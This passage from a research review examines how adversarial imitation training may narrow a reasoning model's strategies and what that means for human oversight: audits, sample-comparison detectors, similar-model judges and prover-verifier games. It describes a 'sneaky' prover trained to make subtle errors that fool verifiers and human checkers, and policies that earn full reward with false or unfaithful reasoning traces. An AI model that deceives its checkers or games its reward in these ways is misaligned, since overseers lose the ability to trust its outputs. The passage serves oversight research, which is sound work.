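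Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and so scores all three models equally. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead rewards the best answer in a set, which favours the varied model over the narrow one but not over the careless one. *DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly with a small bonus for correct answers whose meaning or formulas differ from the rest of the group. The bonus also lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is correct.

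In real models too, pass@k can miss differences in diversity. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after GRPO, but pass@k did not reveal the difference. The two replay methods that Moussa and colleagues compared also had similar pass@128 but differed in how many correct strategies they produced.

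### RARO with several samples

Cai and colleagues tested repeated sampling with a knockout tournament. The critic compares answers in pairs, votes four times on each pair, and passes the winner to the next round. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons and 60 votes.

| Task | Model | One answer | After selection | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, 7B | RARO | 57.8% | 68.4% | Its own critic |
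| DeepMath, 7B | RLVR | 66.2% | 76.9% | Probably the answer key |
| Countdown, 1.5B | RARO | 54.4% | 75.0% | Tournament |
| Countdown, 1.5B | RLVR | 57.7% | 71.0% | Tournament |
| Countdown, 1.5B | SFT | 40.7% | 42.4% | Tournament |

On DeepMath, the winner of RARO's tournament is one of its 16 answers, so RARO's pass@16 is at least 68.4%. The gain of 10.6 points also means that at least 10.6% of the test problems, or about 67 of the 635, received both right and wrong answers, so RARO had not collapsed to one fixed answer per problem.

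The RLVR figure for DeepMath may not be comparable with RARO's. Cai and colleagues give two sets of RLVR results, one selected with the answer key and one described as using the same settings as RARO. The sets differ for the two smaller models (66.1% and 59.7% with 1.5 billion parameters, 75.8% and 67.5% with 3 billion). For the 7-billion-parameter model, both sets contain 76.9%, so that result was probably selected with the answer key. If so, it is RLVR's full pass@16, while RARO's 68.4% is only a lower bound on RARO's pass@16, and the 8.5-point gap doesn't show which model's answers varied more.

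Comparisons under the same settings show similar gains. With 1.5 billion parameters, RARO gained 12.0 points and RLVR 8.8. With 3 billion, RARO gained 10.4 and RLVR 11.7. On Countdown, RARO gained 20.6 points and RLVR 13.3. If each model judged its own answers, part of RARO's advantage could come from its training as a critic. This difference in training could also explain why SFT gained so little.

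Like the careless model, RARO can gain from repeated sampling while always using the same method. On Countdown, its 16 traces may try expressions in different orders. Sampling helped less when quality was harder to judge. For poetry, selection did not change the 7-billion-parameter model's 25.0% win rate against published poems. The sampled poems may have been equally good, or the critic may have ranked them differently from GPT-5, which judged the results.

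### R-AIRL and a comparison with SFT

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses its critic to pick the trace with the highest average reward out of 16. This beat a random choice from the same traces in 26 of 27 combinations of model, data set and reward density. The median gain was 2.5 points, and the one loss was 1.0 point. The median gain is about equal to the margin of error in many of the individual results.

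Fanconi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing among answers from SFT models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a critic trained on sparse rewards. In the weighted vote, each answer counts in proportion to the score the critic gives it.

| Samples | Majority vote | Critic's choice | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
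| 5 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 85.7% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

With two samples, a vote can't choose between two different answers, so the critic is much more useful. With 16, the vote does better because correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. The weighted vote reaches 86.5%, about the same as a single answer from the model trained with R-AIRL (85.8%). Repeatedly sampling the SFT model could therefore already provide much of the accuracy that adversarial training added to single answers.

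These results also allow a rough comparison of diversity in the SFT and R-AIRL models. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen model had almost the same pass@1 after SFT (48.1%) as after R-AIRL with sparse rewards (48.5%). Choosing the answer the critic scored highest out of 16 added 7.0 points for the SFT model but only 3.0 for the R-AIRL model. With sparse rewards, selection added more to the SFT model's score in all six combinations of three models and two data sets, though on GSM8K the R-AIRL models also had fewer errors left to correct. With denser rewards, the SFT model gained more in some cases and the R-AIRL model in others.

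The smaller gains could mean that adversarial training made the models fail more consistently on the same problems, or that the critic had become worse at judging policies trained to earn high scores from it. Measuring both models' pass@16 against an answer key would distinguish these explanations, because that measurement doesn't use the critic. It would not show whether the models' correct solutions used fewer strategies.

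## What narrowing would mean for human oversight

People who oversee a model can read only a small share of its output, so they rely on spot checks, comparisons between samples, and other models acting as judges. If the model used fewer reasoning strategies, some of these checks would become easier and others less reliable. The published experiments on adversarial imitation measure neither effect, so most of the evidence comes from related training methods and ordinary language models.

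### Fewer kinds of solution to check

Suppose an auditor reads 100 of a policy's solutions to problems like the odd-numbers question. If the policy always pairs the ends, all 100 help the auditor learn where pairing goes wrong, but if it uses four strategies equally often, the auditor sees only about 25 examples of each. A policy with one strategy is also easier to predict on the next problem.

This advantage holds only if the other strategies are gone, not just rare. A strategy the policy uses once in 1,000 solutions would be missing from 90% of such audits but would appear about 1,000 times in a million solutions. A nearly collapsed policy could therefore surprise an auditor more than a varied one.

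Imitating experts could also keep solutions readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions.

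Unlike an answer key, a critic that reads whole traces could discourage this drift, because unintelligible text looks nothing like an expert's. The variety that made checking harder in this experiment was all within individual solutions, so a policy that uses one strategy per solution and varies it between samples would not have this problem.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a prover, which solves problems, and a smaller verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. Each round has two steps:

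1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and contractors could check its solutions just as well. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%.

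The game resembles adversarial imitation, but its verifier learns from an answer key instead of from the difference between expert and policy. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score, which is closer to how a critic trains a policy. Contractors' accuracy then did not change significantly from round to round, but this was a pilot study with design flaws. On this evidence, rewarding solutions for convincing a model was not enough to make them easier for people to check.

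Nobody counted strategies in these experiments, so the gain in readability cannot be attributed to narrowing. One result suggests that narrowing can even make it harder to train a robust verifier. When the reward put more weight on playing the assigned role, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had each settled into a distinct style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

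Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of school mathematics problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a single model trained in their version of the original game reached 22.3%. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

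A translator might let a policy keep several strategies while overseers read everything in one clear format. However, Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. A translator could therefore turn a muddled induction into a neat pairing argument, and the translation would still count as faithful. The overseer would then be checking an argument that the solver didn't use to reach its answer.

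### When every sample makes the same mistake

Some automatic checks compare several of a model's responses to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two of them. SelfCheckGPT measures how much the responses differ. Semantic entropy first groups responses that mean the same thing, then calculates the entropy over the groups, so that differences in wording alone do not count as disagreement. Both miss errors that the model repeats in every response.

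Different strategies can expose a mistake that one strategy would hide. Suppose the question gives only the sum 1 + 3 + … + 39, and a model counts 19 terms instead of 20. If it pairs the ends, it multiplies 19 by the average term, 20, and gets 380. If it uses the formula n², it gets 361. If it adds the numbers one by one, it doesn't need the count and gets 400. The table shows what happens as pairing's share grows and the other two strategies split the rest equally.

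| Share of solutions that use pairing | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples all give 380 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.10 | less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.23 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 90% |

If the model miscounts but uses the three strategies equally often, its samples almost always disagree, which alerts a person to check the answer. If it uses pairing 99% of the time, the samples usually all give the same wrong answer, and the error goes unnoticed. When the model counts correctly, all three strategies give 400, so using a mix of them causes no false alarm.

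Like majority voting, these checks depend on wrong answers differing from one another. They can catch a narrow policy's random errors, but not a false premise that leads every strategy to the same wrong answer.

Repeated errors are common enough in ordinary models to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then randomly sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Comparing samples may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

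Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 82–92% on inconsistent errors and 36–54% on self-consistent ones. A large drop was inevitable because they had selected the self-consistent errors for their agreement. But methods that do not compare samples also did worse on these errors. A detector that uses a model's internal activations fell from 92% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

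Giving the detector the activations of a second model that had read the same answer raised the figure from 79% to 87%. A second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

These were short factual questions, where a repeated error probably reflects a false belief rather than a missing strategy. Researchers could easily run the same count on reasoning models by comparing how often all 15 samples give the same wrong answer after SFT and after adversarial imitation, among the problems each model gets wrong. A higher rate after adversarial imitation would directly measure how much less useful comparing samples had become, whether or not the model had lost strategies.

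### Judges that share the model's errors

A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of this called CAPA. It compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so by chance:

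CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. If every question has m options and the models give the right one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is 0.71. If they agree on 70%, it is 0.13, even though their accuracy is the same.

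Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another. After accounting for the judged model's accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

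Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even between models from different developers. This is less encouraging than Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6%, which comes from a single pair of models. An outside judge probably still helps, but the benefit may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations and that their measure covers multiple-choice answers, not free text.

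Adversarial imitation could make models more alike if several developers used demonstrations from the same expert. Models that learned to favour the same strategy would tend to fail on the same problems, and would be poor at evaluating one another.

#### A policy and critic with the same weights

RARO looks like an extreme case, because one model is both the policy and the critic. If the model counts 19 terms in 1 + 3 + … + 39 instead of 20 when it solves a problem, it may make the same mistake when it checks the answer.

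Two features of RARO reduce this risk during training. The critic sees the expert's answer alongside the policy's, whereas Goel and colleagues' judges had no reference answer. The critic also loses reward whenever it picks the policy's answer, so training discourages errors that both roles share. Checking can also be easier than solving. For example, a model that can't find an expression equal to 24 can still check whether a given expression equals 24.

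These protections are weaker once training is over. When the critic selects among several of the policy's answers, it no longer has an expert's answer to compare them with. It can reject a mistake that appears in only some of the answers, but if all of them give the wrong answer, 380, it has no correct one to select.

Kirchner and colleagues' results also call for caution. Their game worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. They suspect a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

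RARO was slightly less accurate on DeepMath when the policy and critic were separate models. A shared model may therefore be better for training, but an overseer would still want an unrelated model for the final check.

### Expert style without expert substance

Having many strategies does not make a policy honest. A policy rewarded for output that looks like an expert's could learn ten ways to write a convincing but faulty proof. A policy with only one strategy could still apply it correctly every time, or report when it doesn't work.

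How much a critic rewards substance depends on how it was trained. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured the correlation between a critic's rewards and the correctness of solutions on school mathematics. The correlation was only 0.18 when the training labels ignored whether the final answers agreed with the expert's. It rose to 0.47 when the labels included this agreement, and to 0.54 when training also used deliberately corrupted expert traces. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between rewards and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A policy trained against the first critic would have had little incentive to reason well, even if it kept many strategies.

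Convincing errors are also hard for people to detect. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover made obvious mistakes in early rounds but subtle ones later, such as translating one sentence of a problem into the wrong equation. Contractors became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds, though this was another pilot study with design flaws.

An answer-only critic does not directly reward or penalise the clarity of a reasoning trace. In Cai and colleagues' Countdown trace with 20 attempts, the RARO policy labels each failed attempt "too high" or "too low". Four of the results it labels "too low" are above the target of 24, including 50, which appears twice. The policy also makes several arithmetic errors. The final expression is correct, so the critic has no basis for marking the answer down.

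A trace can thus earn the full reward even if it contains false statements, irrelevant steps or a strategy that did not produce the answer. It can also become less readable even when training puts no direct pressure on it. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, its output became unintelligible, although the training did not reward this.

Leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward has one advantage for overseers, because the policy earns no reward for making its reasoning look better than it is. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to explain the result, an approach Kim and Lee later tested.

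### Using the critic as an inspection tool

A critic that scores each part of a trace could point a person to the step most likely to be wrong. Fanconi and colleagues tested this with R-AIRL's critics. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed one number or arithmetic sign in each, and kept the final answer. They looked for the largest drop in the critic's reward from one token to the next.

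| Critic's base model | Every token scored, within one token of the error | Every token scored, within seven tokens | Every 15th token scored, within seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47.6% | 54.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.8% | 80.6% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 62.0% | 70.3% | 78.9% |

The highest figure, 86.1%, is less impressive than it looks, because chance would give 56%. The same model's 65.8% within one token is a stronger result, since chance would give 12%.

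The planted errors were the same kinds the critics had learned to detect during training. Every solution contained exactly one error, so the test did not measure how often a critic would flag an error in a correct solution. For errors that models made naturally, Fanconi and colleagues show examples in which the reward drops at the first wrong step, but they do not report a success rate.

The solutions came from an SFT model that had never trained against these critics. A policy trained against them would learn to avoid the errors they penalise, so its remaining errors would tend to be ones the critics miss. Narrowing could make this worse, because a critic trained mostly on solutions that use pairing would have little experience with induction and might be least reliable on the unusual solutions that most need checking.

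An overseer can read the explanations that RARO's critic gives for its verdicts, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to extract a short, stable set of criteria from them. The critic's preferences may combine many hidden factors and can change greatly during training, so criteria inferred from the final critic might not explain the rewards that shaped the policy earlier. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for recognisable concepts in the critic's internal activations, or training a simpler model with explicit criteria to reproduce its verdicts.

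The critic's explanations are easiest to check on the tasks where overseers need them least. In the published Countdown example, the critic calculates the value of both expressions, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In the poetry example, it first praises the second poem for imagery that relates directly to the *Titanic*, then says the same poem does not explicitly use tragedy. It picks that poem as the winner, and a reader can't tell from the explanation which quality earned the reward.
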